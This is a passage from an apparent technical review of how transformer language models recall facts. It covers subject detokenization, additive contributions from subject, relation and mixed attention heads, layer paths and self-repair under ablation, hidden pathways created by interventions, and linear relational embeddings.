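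Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving a word from an internal dictionary. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because the result improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP output up from zero, with no sudden switch from failure to success. This is weaker evidence against a lookup than it seems, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Even an all-or-nothing lookup could have a gradual effect if only part of its output reached the residual stream.

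A more serious limitation for factual recall is that their method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so it excludes every word that the tokenizer always splits. Busigin and Pinter note that this rules out rare words, technical terms and most proper names. "Pietro Mennea" has no single-token version, so whether its four tokens go through the same two steps at the same layers is untested. The *Fact Finding* results suggest that real names follow a similar order, but they cover only athletes in one model.

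### Does the model need to resolve the name at all?

Another way to find out whether a state represents a whole name is to have the model describe it. *Patchscopes* (2024) takes a hidden state from one prompt, inserts it into a second prompt in place of a dummy word, and lets the model continue. To study entity resolution, the point at which the last subject token identifies the full subject, the second prompt gave examples of names followed by short descriptions. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the states at "Wales" from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B produced a description of Wales. Layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of royal titles, and layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself, with her dates. The state at "Wales" had gradually taken in more of the words before it.

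Hochman and colleagues applied this test to nearly 2,000 names of several tokens in each of two models. For each fact, they had already identified a primary path, a small set of layers whose processing of the subject was enough to produce the answer. They inserted the state from each layer on that path into the description prompt and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. It did so for only 12.9% of the primary paths in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B. The models could therefore usually recall the fact even when the test could not recover the name from any state on the path.

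This could mean that the model retrieves a fact without first fully identifying the subject. The *Fact Finding* results make that plausible, since the sport became readable gradually and different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. Part of a name may also be enough, as when "Mitsubishi" was sufficient to recall that the company's headquarters are in Tokyo. Some correct answers may be guesses from how a name sounds.

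The test can also miss a name that the model has resolved, because it requires the model to spell out the full name from one vector, which is more than recall requires. The state for "Angela Merkel" might distinguish her from everyone else without letting the model reproduce every token. Token erasure makes this more likely, because the separate tokens become hard to read at the same position and in the same early layers. Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler prompt to get the model to repeat a word, and recovered 77.4% of naturally split words from at least one layer of Llama-2-7B. Their rate isn't directly comparable, because they mostly tested words rather than full names and searched every layer, but it shows how much the result can depend on the material and the procedure.

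Part of the difference may come from which layers Hochman and colleagues examined. LLaMA's primary paths ended at around layer 5 on average, while Kaplan and colleagues had most success with states from layers 5 to 7, and Diana appeared at layer 6. Many paths may end before the name becomes easy to decode. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Hochman and colleagues also found alternative paths that ended around layers 14 and 18 in the two models, and the name was decodable in even fewer of those. These longer paths skip many layers, so their states may be unusual in other ways.

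Decoding can also fail because of the receiving model. *Patchscopes* reports that inserting states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B generally gave better descriptions than inserting them back into the 7B model, so the smaller model's states contained information that it failed to decode. A trained decoder might recover more. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that uses a separately trained vector for each layer to prompt the model to regenerate a name from its last token's state. Using this decoder on the primary paths would help to distinguish missing identities from failures of the decoding prompt.

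For now, the low rates show that recall does not require a state from which this prompt can recover the full name, but not that the model can skip detokenization. In Pythia, removing the early attention that joins the tokens ruined the recall of athletes' sports. Llama-2 usually failed to recall the capitals of the countries whose names were split into several tokens when the MLP outputs promoting those names were missing.

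### Long, rare and shared names

Longer sequences need more layers, but not in proportion to their length. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments on Llama-2-7B, words in two pieces were mostly complete by layer 2 and words in six pieces by layer 6. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. The middle pieces pass information along, and several can do so in parallel. The distance the information travels also matters. When two three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the process was mostly complete by layer 3, compared with layer 5 when they differed in the first.

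The way a model encodes word order has a larger effect. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took 1 to 5 layers to assemble a name. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, such as GPT-2, took 5 to 10. Layer numbers from GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to where this happens in newer models.

A model doesn't always need the last token of a long name to identify the subject. Feucht and colleagues note that "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower. In Pythia, the main extraction head sometimes read from the second-to-last token of an athlete's name, and the Google DeepMind team suspects that the model had already identified those athletes by that token. In such cases, an experiment that examines only the last subject token would miss part of the process.

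Rare names are harder to decode, but it is less clear that they take longer. *Patchscopes* compared the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. In both groups, the generated descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over about the first five layers, then slowly less similar. The scores for rare subjects were much lower, which suggests that the model forms a poorer representation of them, or none, but doesn't show that the same representation forms later. Most of the other evidence comes from subjects the model knows well, because Feucht and colleagues and the *Fact Finding* team filtered for correct answers, and Yona and colleagues chose popular subjects.

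Shared names raise a different problem, because several subjects may have the same last token. Attention to the first name can separate Michael Jackson from Jesse Jackson, but may not separate them completely at every neuron. Yona and colleagues list the same neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond partly to that word, not just to the subject.

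Joining a name's tokens can't distinguish two people with exactly the same name, so the model needs the surrounding text. But a left-to-right model processes the name without access to the words that come after it. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes a way around this in experiments, which is to give the model the sentence twice and take the hidden state from the second mention of the name, when the whole sentence is available as context.

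## Does one component supply the answer, or do several contributions add up?

After subject enrichment, the vector at "Colosseum" contains many facts about the building, but completing the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" requires only one of them. In Geva and colleagues' account, attention heads at the final token extract only the requested attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found a less selective process when they examined individual heads in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads raised the scores of words connected with the subject, whether or not those words fitted the prompt. Other components raised the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scored highest because it received both increases.

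### What counts as additive

Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so every answer is trivially a sum. Chughtai and colleagues use "additive" more narrowly, for cases that meet three conditions. Several components must each directly and independently raise the correct answer's score relative to the average score of all words. These components must favour meaningfully different sets of words. Their outputs must reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if none of them ranks it first alone.

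Their toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorize the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. It could also add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. A positive total then means "true":

- 4 is divisible only by 2, so it scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (false).
- 9 is divisible only by 3, so it also scores −0.5 (false).
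- 6 is divisible by both, so it scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 (true).

Neither test alone can identify the multiples of 6, but their sum can. Requiring the components to differ excludes a model that runs the same test twice and only raises its confidence.

In factual recall, the two tests correspond to two sets of words. The set S contains the subject's attributes, which are any correct answers to questions about the Colosseum, such as "Rome" or "ancient". The set R contains the possible answers to the relation, here the names of countries, and "Italy" is in both sets.

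Both sets are visible in the model's final ranking. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. For "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", the top four were Cambridge, Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford, but "CBE", a British honour, came 31st and "cosmology" 47th in the whole vocabulary. Neither is a university, so their high ranks suggest that the model had retrieved facts about Hawking other than his university.

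### Splitting a head's contribution by token

Ordinary direct logit attribution can't show whether a head's contribution to "Italy" came from "Colosseum" or from "country". Chughtai and colleagues separated the two by using the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. Apart from some rescaling, a head's contribution to the score of a word w is

contribution(w) = Σₖ aₖ (xₖ W · u_w)

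Here aₖ is the final token's attention to token k, xₖ is the hidden state at that token, W combines the head's weights, and u_w is the vector that turns a hidden state into a score for w. The subject's share is the sum of the terms for the subject's tokens, and the relation's share is the sum of those for the relation's tokens. Head 22 in layer 23 (L23H22) raised the score for "Italy" by 0.96 through the Colosseum's tokens and by 0.30 through the relation's tokens.

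The team averaged these shares over all prompts with the same relation and classified each head by the ratio between them. A head is a subject head for that relation if the subject's share of the correct answer's score is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's share is more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. The team concedes that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy.

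### Four contributions to "Italy"

Subject heads read from the enriched subject and raise words in S. To see what each head extracts, Chughtai and colleagues applied its weights directly to the vector at the last subject token, as if the head attended only to that token. For the Colosseum, L17H2 produced "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". L21H9 produced "tennis" for Roger Federer but "fight" for the Colosseum, so its speciality is only roughly "sport". Chughtai and colleagues say that subject heads also "misfire". For example, a subject head still raises "basketball" significantly when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

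Relation heads read from words such as "country" and raise the scores of many members of R, largely regardless of the subject. With the Eiffel Tower as the subject, the strongest relation head for countries ranked "territory" first, "England" fifth and "France" only eleventh. The strongest one for sports gave high ranks to things people can play, including the violin. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects did not reduce performance on average for sports. The same swap slightly narrowed the gap between the correct answer and the other subject's answer for countries, so these heads may carry a little information about the subject.

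Mixed heads perform both functions. For the Colosseum, L23H22 ranks "Italy" first, while L26H8 puts "Rome" slightly ahead of "Italy". The MLP layers at the final token behave more like relation heads, at least in their direct effect on the scores. Their combined output generally gave the correct answer no advantage over other members of R. For the Eiffel Tower, it favoured Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia.

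The invented numbers below show how these contributions could select "Italy" even though each component ranks another word first.

| Component (invented scores) | Italy | Rome | Spain | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0.0 | **2.0** | 1.0 |
| Mixed head | 1.5 | **1.7** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | **1.5** |
| Sum | **6.0** | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

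If these were the only four words, "Italy" would get about 77% of the probability and "Rome" 13%. Without the relation head, "Italy" would score only 4.5 to "Rome"'s 4.2, and its probability would fall to about 54%. Converting scores to probabilities exaggerates differences, so raising the scores of some wrong answers does little harm as long as the right one is well ahead. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this is one reason models might learn additive mechanisms. They also suspect that several short routes are easier to learn than one route with many dependent steps. Both ideas are speculative because they did not study training.

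### How the mix changes with the relation

For "plays the sport of", the ten heads that contribute most to the correct answer are two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. For "is in the country of", they are four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. Over the whole dataset, subject heads contribute 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the score.

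The team also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. The table shows the percentage increase in loss.

| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
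| is in the country of | 0.51 | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

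Every group matters for every relation, but no group is always the most important. Removing relation heads does great damage for companies and hardly any for macronutrients. Comparing percentages between relations needs care because their normal losses differ. Removing subject heads appears to hurt "is in the country of" more than "is from the country of" (250% against 197%), but the loss actually rises less for the first (about 1.3) than for the second (about 2.3). Each relation also has only 6 to 15 prompts.

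The 17% for subject heads in the sport prompts is surprising, because Chughtai and colleagues count L16H20 among those heads, and Google DeepMind turned it into a nearly perfect classifier of athletes' sports in the same model. But the two experiments measure different things. Google DeepMind compared only the scores of three sports, so anything that raised all three equally cancelled out. The team also guesses that the golf example in its prompts led the model to answer with a sport, since without it the model put significant weight on continuing with "his" or "her". One head may therefore be enough to choose among sports while other components make the answer a sport. The mixed heads also favour the correct sport, which limits the damage from removing the subject heads.

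Some heads serve several relations. L13H31 is an important relation head for both sports and countries. When Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 CounterFact prompts through the model, the words this head raised most were about places. The researchers suggest that it raises "basketball" because the word can begin the name of a place, such as a basketball stadium. L18H25, which seems to specialize in transport and consumables, contributes to sports through words like "golf" (also a car) and "track". Two relations can therefore share a head even if neither matches its general function.

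### How far the evidence goes

The main results come from one model and a handwritten dataset. The paper reports 106 prompts, but the counts it lists for the ten relations add up to 93. The dataset covers clear-cut categories such as countries and sports, and leaves out answers that have synonyms or that the model could copy from the subject's name. A prompt was accepted if the correct answer was in the model's top ten, which is a loose rule for a study of how added contributions select one word, but the correct answer ranked first for most prompts.

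Briefer checks on the sport and country prompts found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though the types were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9B. One of its relation heads favoured the right sport for each athlete, because information about the athlete had already reached the relation tokens. This can happen because every prompt names the subject before the relation. A contribution from "sport" may therefore also carry information about the subject.

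Direct logit attribution also doesn't show where a head got its information, so it can't establish that the heads work independently. Google DeepMind found that much of the effect of the second to sixth most important heads in the athlete task came from L16H20, which had written to the athlete's last name token before those heads read from it. Chughtai and colleagues list one of those heads, L21H9, as a separate subject head for sport. L16H20 and L21H9 add separately to the final score, but L21H9's contribution depends partly on L16H20. The final contributions also affect each other slightly, because the model rescales the total before computing word scores.

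Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports similar patterns in an 18-layer model. The researchers isolated a direction in the layer 9 hidden state at "Jordan" that responds to basketball. Many heads in several later layers used this direction to raise the score for "basketball", and the same heads did the equivalent for baseball and tennis. The researchers compared "basketball" with "golf", so the experiment was not designed to find components that raise the score of every sport. They present the experiment as preliminary.

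A later case study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined what the subject and the relation each contribute to the answer. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer model assigned "basketball" a 65% probability. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a large set of features that are easier to interpret, then traced how those features influenced one another. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that raised the scores of sports in general. Another ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer's score but a much smaller effect on the other path.

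This is good evidence for two parallel contributions, but the experiment holds every head's attention fixed at its normal values. It therefore can't detect any effect of the word "sport" on how strongly heads attend to "Jordan", so some of the apparent independence may come from the method.

Contributions can also be negative. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers, which a model gives one after another. Attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores and raised those of new ones. Most heads contributed to both effects. A full account of the sum therefore has to include the components that Chughtai and colleagues left out when they calculated each group's share.

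### Does the relation select, or only add?

The additive account is compatible with the three-step account's order of stages and main kinds of component, since it still needs early MLP layers to enrich the subject and attention heads to read the result. Chughtai and colleagues present it as a fuller description of the same process. Popovič and Färber, who also describe it as a refinement, adapted the method of splitting contributions by token to probes that identify the relation in a sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe given each head's whole contribution just before the answer chose the right relation out of five 91% of the time. With only the part that came from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the answer position from other tokens, as both accounts predict.

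The accounts differ on what the relation does at the final step. In the formula for a head's contribution, the relation can add its own terms, which raise the scores of countries in general, or it can change aₖ, the head's attention to the subject. The second effect is the selective "query" in Geva and colleagues' account. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of clear examples of it, all involving countries. For instance, head L17H2 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city.

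Niwa and colleagues found further evidence of selection in prompts whose answers depend on the year. Changing the relation altered which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did. Removing what the most relation-sensitive of these heads carried from the subject showed that they help produce the correct answer. The researchers also found that contributions from two routes, one through the subject and one directly from the year, add up. Selection and addition can thus occur together, with the relation adjusting how strongly each head contributes to the sum.

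Some facts seem to require selection. Suppose a word gets one point for belonging to S and one for belonging to R. The right answer scores higher than every other word only if it is the only word in both sets. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) guarantee this by assuming that no two relations share an answer, as with presidents and capitals. They also prove that a simplified one-head model goes through a training stage where it predicts answers from the relation alone, much like a relation head.

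But many relations share possible answers. Mozart was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna. Both cities are linked to Mozart and both are possible birthplaces, so simply adding those two kinds of support would leave them tied. Chughtai and colleagues' prompts barely test this problem, because their questions about the same subject, such as Tom Brady's sport and league, have different kinds of answer.

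Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied the case where all relations share the same set of possible answers. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations. Each subject's vector came to resemble a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the MLP used the relation to select one of them. When the researchers altered the attribute for one relation, the model's answer for that relation changed and its other answers mostly stayed the same. They then froze the MLP and gave it subject vectors for a new set of facts. It still answered many of them correctly, so it had learned a general way of selecting attributes.

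When models' vectors were too small to hold all the facts, 78 to 84% of their errors gave an attribute of the right subject, but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. A similar error would be answering "Vienna" when asked where Mozart was born.

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to select, but the evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues showed only that simple probes could read many attributes from the subject's hidden state, which fits the additive account just as well. In Lv and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, attention heads bring in "France" and a late MLP layer turns it into "Paris", which also suggests that recall involves more than a simple sum. Direct logit attribution would attribute "Paris" to that layer and miss its dependence on those heads. Chughtai and colleagues found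 that the MLP layers in Pythia had indirect effects that depended on the subject for some relations, but they did not explain them.

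## Can the same fact be computed at different positions and layers?

In the three-step account, the model looks up facts at the subject's tokens. But the late MLP layer that turns "France" into "Paris" in GPT-2 small suggests that some of the lookup happens at the final token. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found late processing in a larger model too, at both the relation's tokens and the final token. Hochman and colleagues looked only at the subject's tokens and found that different sets of layers there can lead to the same answer.

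### Lookup after the subject

"Mozart's mother is" should be completed with "Maria", and "Mozart's father is" with "Leopold". Because of the causal mask, the hidden states at "Mozart's" are identical in the two prompts. They may contain both names, but they can't depend on which parent the prompt goes on to mention, so the right name has to be selected at a later token.

Yu and colleagues studied 889 prompts of this form in Llama-2-7B. They kept only facts that the model could also use in a two-step question, so these are facts it knows well. Their method, logit flow, scores each neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of the answer:

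importance(v) = log p(answer | h + v) − log p(answer | h)

Here h is the state before the neuron's output v is added. The team also split the attention heads into neuron-like parts and scored those according to the position they read from. This finds the neurons that promote the answer directly. To find earlier neurons that help indirectly, the team took the 300 most important attention neurons and calculated which MLP neurons, at which positions, did most to activate them. The results suggested four stages:

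| Stage | Tokens | Components | "Mozart's mother is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity subject enrichment | Subject | MLP neurons | Add facts about Mozart |
| Entity attribute extraction | Subject | Attention neurons | Read those facts |
| Relation subject enrichment | Relation and final | MLP neurons | Combine the facts with "mother" |
| Relation attribute extraction | Relation and final | Attention and MLP neurons | Promote "Maria" |

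The first two stages, mostly in layers 7 to 20, match Geva and colleagues' account. The last two, in layers 20 to 31, add a second lookup that uses both Mozart's features and the relation. The method scores neurons, but the team summed the scores for each layer and position, so the results are evidence about the order of the stages and the kinds of component involved.

As a check, the researchers measured how strongly each hidden state favoured the right relative over the conflicting one, such as "Maria" over "Leopold". At the subject, the difference was small in every layer, which the causal mask makes almost inevitable. But it rose sharply after about layer 19 at both the relation's tokens and the final token, so the model had begun to favour "Maria" before the end of the prompt.

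It is less clear how much the answer depends on the relation's tokens. Yu and colleagues used activation patching on the same kind of prompt and found that these tokens mattered less than logit flow had suggested. They think this is because patching combines the attention and MLP contributions. The results may also differ because logit flow measures how strongly a neuron promotes the answer, and the model may not need that neuron if the final token can get the same information directly from the subject.

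Mistakes on two-step questions give better evidence that the state at the relation has an effect. The answer to "Mozart's mother's spouse is" should be "Leopold", but the state at "mother" is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", so it already favours "Maria". On 568 such questions about people, Llama-2-7B ranked the right person above two likely wrong answers 52.3% of the time and preferred the answer to the first step, here "Maria", 42.4% of the time. Patching showed that the late layers at the first relation token had more influence when the model made this mistake. The same was true in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

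Timing seems to be part of the problem. "Maria" appears at the word "mother" only in late layers, after the layers that could have added facts about her. Yu and colleagues therefore added a connection called back attention, which feeds states from late layers back into layer 6. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the new connection and compared the result with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

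### Which layers does a fact need?

Hochman and colleagues wanted to know which layers have to process the subject's tokens for the model to recall a particular fact. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". Their procedure has three parts:

1. **Locking.** The researchers copy the subject's state after one layer into all the later layers, so that nothing more can change at those tokens. They look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". For Merkel this is layer 9.
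2. **Isolating.** They choose a few layers to process Merkel's name, each taking the output of the one before. The layers in between receive states from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name or to pass information about her to later tokens.
3. **Searching.** Starting from the name's input vectors, they make the longest jump that still gives "German", then repeat this from the layer they have reached.

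For Merkel, jumping straight to layer 4 works, but jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model wrongly answer "English". The output of layer 4 can go directly into layer 8, followed by layer 9, so these three layers of processing at Merkel's name are enough. The researchers call such a path minimal, meaning that every layer in it is needed, though a different path might be shorter.

They applied this to 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models, using only prompts with a correct, single-token answer. The table also includes the alternative paths from a second search.

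| Average over paths | LLaMA 3.1 8B, primary | LLaMA 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length, counting the input vectors as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The early end points agree with previous evidence that subject enrichment finishes in the early to middle layers. Most facts needed several layers, which counts against the idea that a single layer stores each one. The evidence for skipping is much stronger in Qwen, where 78.6% of the primary paths left out at least one layer before the end point, than in LLaMA, where 33.1% did. Path length varied between relations, but not consistently across the two models.

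The state at the end of the path is essential. When the researchers replaced it and all later states with those of the other subject, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. But this state is often not enough by itself. When they supplied it to all the later layers but the earlier layers contained only the other subject's states, the model failed on 44.5% of the LLaMA prompts and 56.1% of the Qwen prompts.

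This is because later tokens often read from the subject before the path is complete. In half of LLaMA's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later tokens. About 15% of all paths needed this in layer 0, before the model could have looked up much about the subject. Yu and colleagues' account suggests this may be because later tokens receive part of the name and do some of the lookup themselves. The path experiments can't confirm this, because they only trace layers at the subject's tokens.

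In the second search, Hochman and colleagues let the computation finish later than the original end point, and found a different path for 80.1% of LLaMA's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. They also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. At least one of these hybrids gave the right answer for 35.4% of LLaMA's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's. A layer in one path therefore doesn't always have an exact counterpart in the other. More paths may exist, because the search tries only a small share of the possible combinations.

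### Self-repair

This redundancy complicates ablation, in which researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with an uninformative one, to see whether the model depends on it. The model may still give the same answer only because other components make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

The clearest example is a task that involves no stored facts. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Three attention heads normally do much of the copying of the name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average lead of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group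 alone.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can partly compensate when an earlier layer is disrupted during factual recall. They ran Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and replaced one layer's output at the final token with that layer's output from other prompts. In their examples, when they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

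Self-repair means that an ablation can badly underestimate what a component does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because self-repair restores the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found the effect in several families of models on ordinary text, but it varied so much between prompts that researchers can't simply correct for it. For some prompts, removing a head even improved the prediction.

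Part of the effect occurs because the model rescales the residual stream before computing word scores. Removing a helpful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left, including the other support for the answer, even though no other component has taken over. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair doesn't require any component to switch on. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then changed these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict:

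contribution = a + γλ

The value of λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it matches the opposite verdict. The constant a is the component's contribution when λ is 0. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components, 68 followed a roughly straight line, rather than the flat line and sudden rise expected from a backup that stays idle until the signal is gone. Of those 68, 52 had a negative γ. Many of them work against the verdict in a normal run, so weakening the main signal also weakens this effect.

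Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Seven followed the same pattern, all with a negative γ. This is good evidence against a sudden switch on these two tasks, but neither involves completing a fact, so the result may not apply to recalling "Paris" or "German". Either explanation creates the same practical problem for ablation. Gong and colleagues prove that tests on single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish an idle backup from a component that does nothing. They recommend removing the main components first, then checking which others have become more important.

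### Does the model use the alternative paths?

The experiments on self-repair mostly concern contributions at the final token, whereas Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths in deeper layers at the subject's tokens. They concede that the model may never use these paths in an ordinary run, and that the paths could be useless leftovers from training. Their locking experiment gives some reason to take these possibilities seriously. If LLaMA can answer correctly with the subject's state frozen after layer 5, it doesn't need the deeper layers at those tokens, even if those layers could also compute the fact.

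The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. In another version of the search, the researchers gave skipped layers an earlier state of the same subject instead of states from a different subject. The primary paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The researchers suspect that information about the wrong subject had forced the model to compute the answer earlier. Without it, a search that always makes the longest possible jump can delay the computation. The lengths of the alternative paths changed much less, so the number of steps is a more reliable finding than their location.

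An intervention can also produce the right answer in a way the model normally doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) tested this in factual recall, using pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researchers searched an MLP layer for a single direction that would change the first answer to the second when patched. They found such directions, but replacing the layer's whole inner state had almost no effect. The successful patch had activated a normally dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that some researchers think such effects can still be meaningful.

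*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often create states unlike any that occur naturally. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Hochman and colleagues moved whole states rather than searching for a special direction, so their method is less vulnerable to the MLP problem. Still, their search keeps arrangements because they work, including ones that never occur in an ordinary run, such as layer 8 receiving layer 4's output directly.

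In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four models, made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, and then optimized interventions to change which pronoun a model predicted. When the planted pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100% of successful interventions relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted type of intervention on subject–verb agreement. None of these tasks tested factual recall, and checking for unusual activity can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range. Hidden pathways are therefore a realistic explanation for some alternative paths,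 but the results don't show how many.

Two paths may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different connections, even when the search was repeated with the same group of tokens, but connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paths for Merkel's mother tongue may likewise take similar steps in different layers. The successful hybrids are consistent with this, since the later layers of one path could continue from a state the other path produced.

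## Are some relations recalled differently from others?

GPT-J can name many countries' capitals and many companies' chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace most of the computation behind such answers with a simple formula, fitted separately for each relation. The formula gave the same answer as the model about 84% of the time for capitals, but at most 6% of the time for chief executives. GPT-J may recall the two relations in different ways, but the gap has several other possible explanations.

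### Replacing layers with a linear map

The formula is a linear relational embedding (LRE). It starts from the subject's hidden state s, taken at the last subject token in an early or middle layer, and estimates the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

W is a matrix, b is a constant vector and β is a single number. The formula is an affine map, the equivalent of a straight line for vectors. The model computes the answer from s through many layers of attention and MLPs, and an affine map is not guaranteed to approximate that computation closely.

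Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from the model itself, without training anything. They took eight subjects for a relation, such as eight musicians for "plays the instrument". For each one they worked out the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state changes when a number in s changes slightly. If the states were single numbers, the Jacobian would be the slope of a curve at one point. They then averaged over the eight subjects:

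W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian for subject i, and F(sᵢ) is the final state the model computes for that subject. For each musician, the researchers put the other seven in the prompt as worked examples, so that the model would answer with an instrument and not another plausible word.

The averaged slope was too shallow. Moving from one athlete's state to another's changed the model's final state about 2.5 times as much as W predicted, and for countries and their capitals the change was about 4.2 times as large as predicted. The scale factor β corrects for this. It also controls how much the subject affects the map's answer. With β at 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, and its average agreement with GPT-J was 17%. Agreement rose to 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25, the value the researchers used for every relation in GPT-J.

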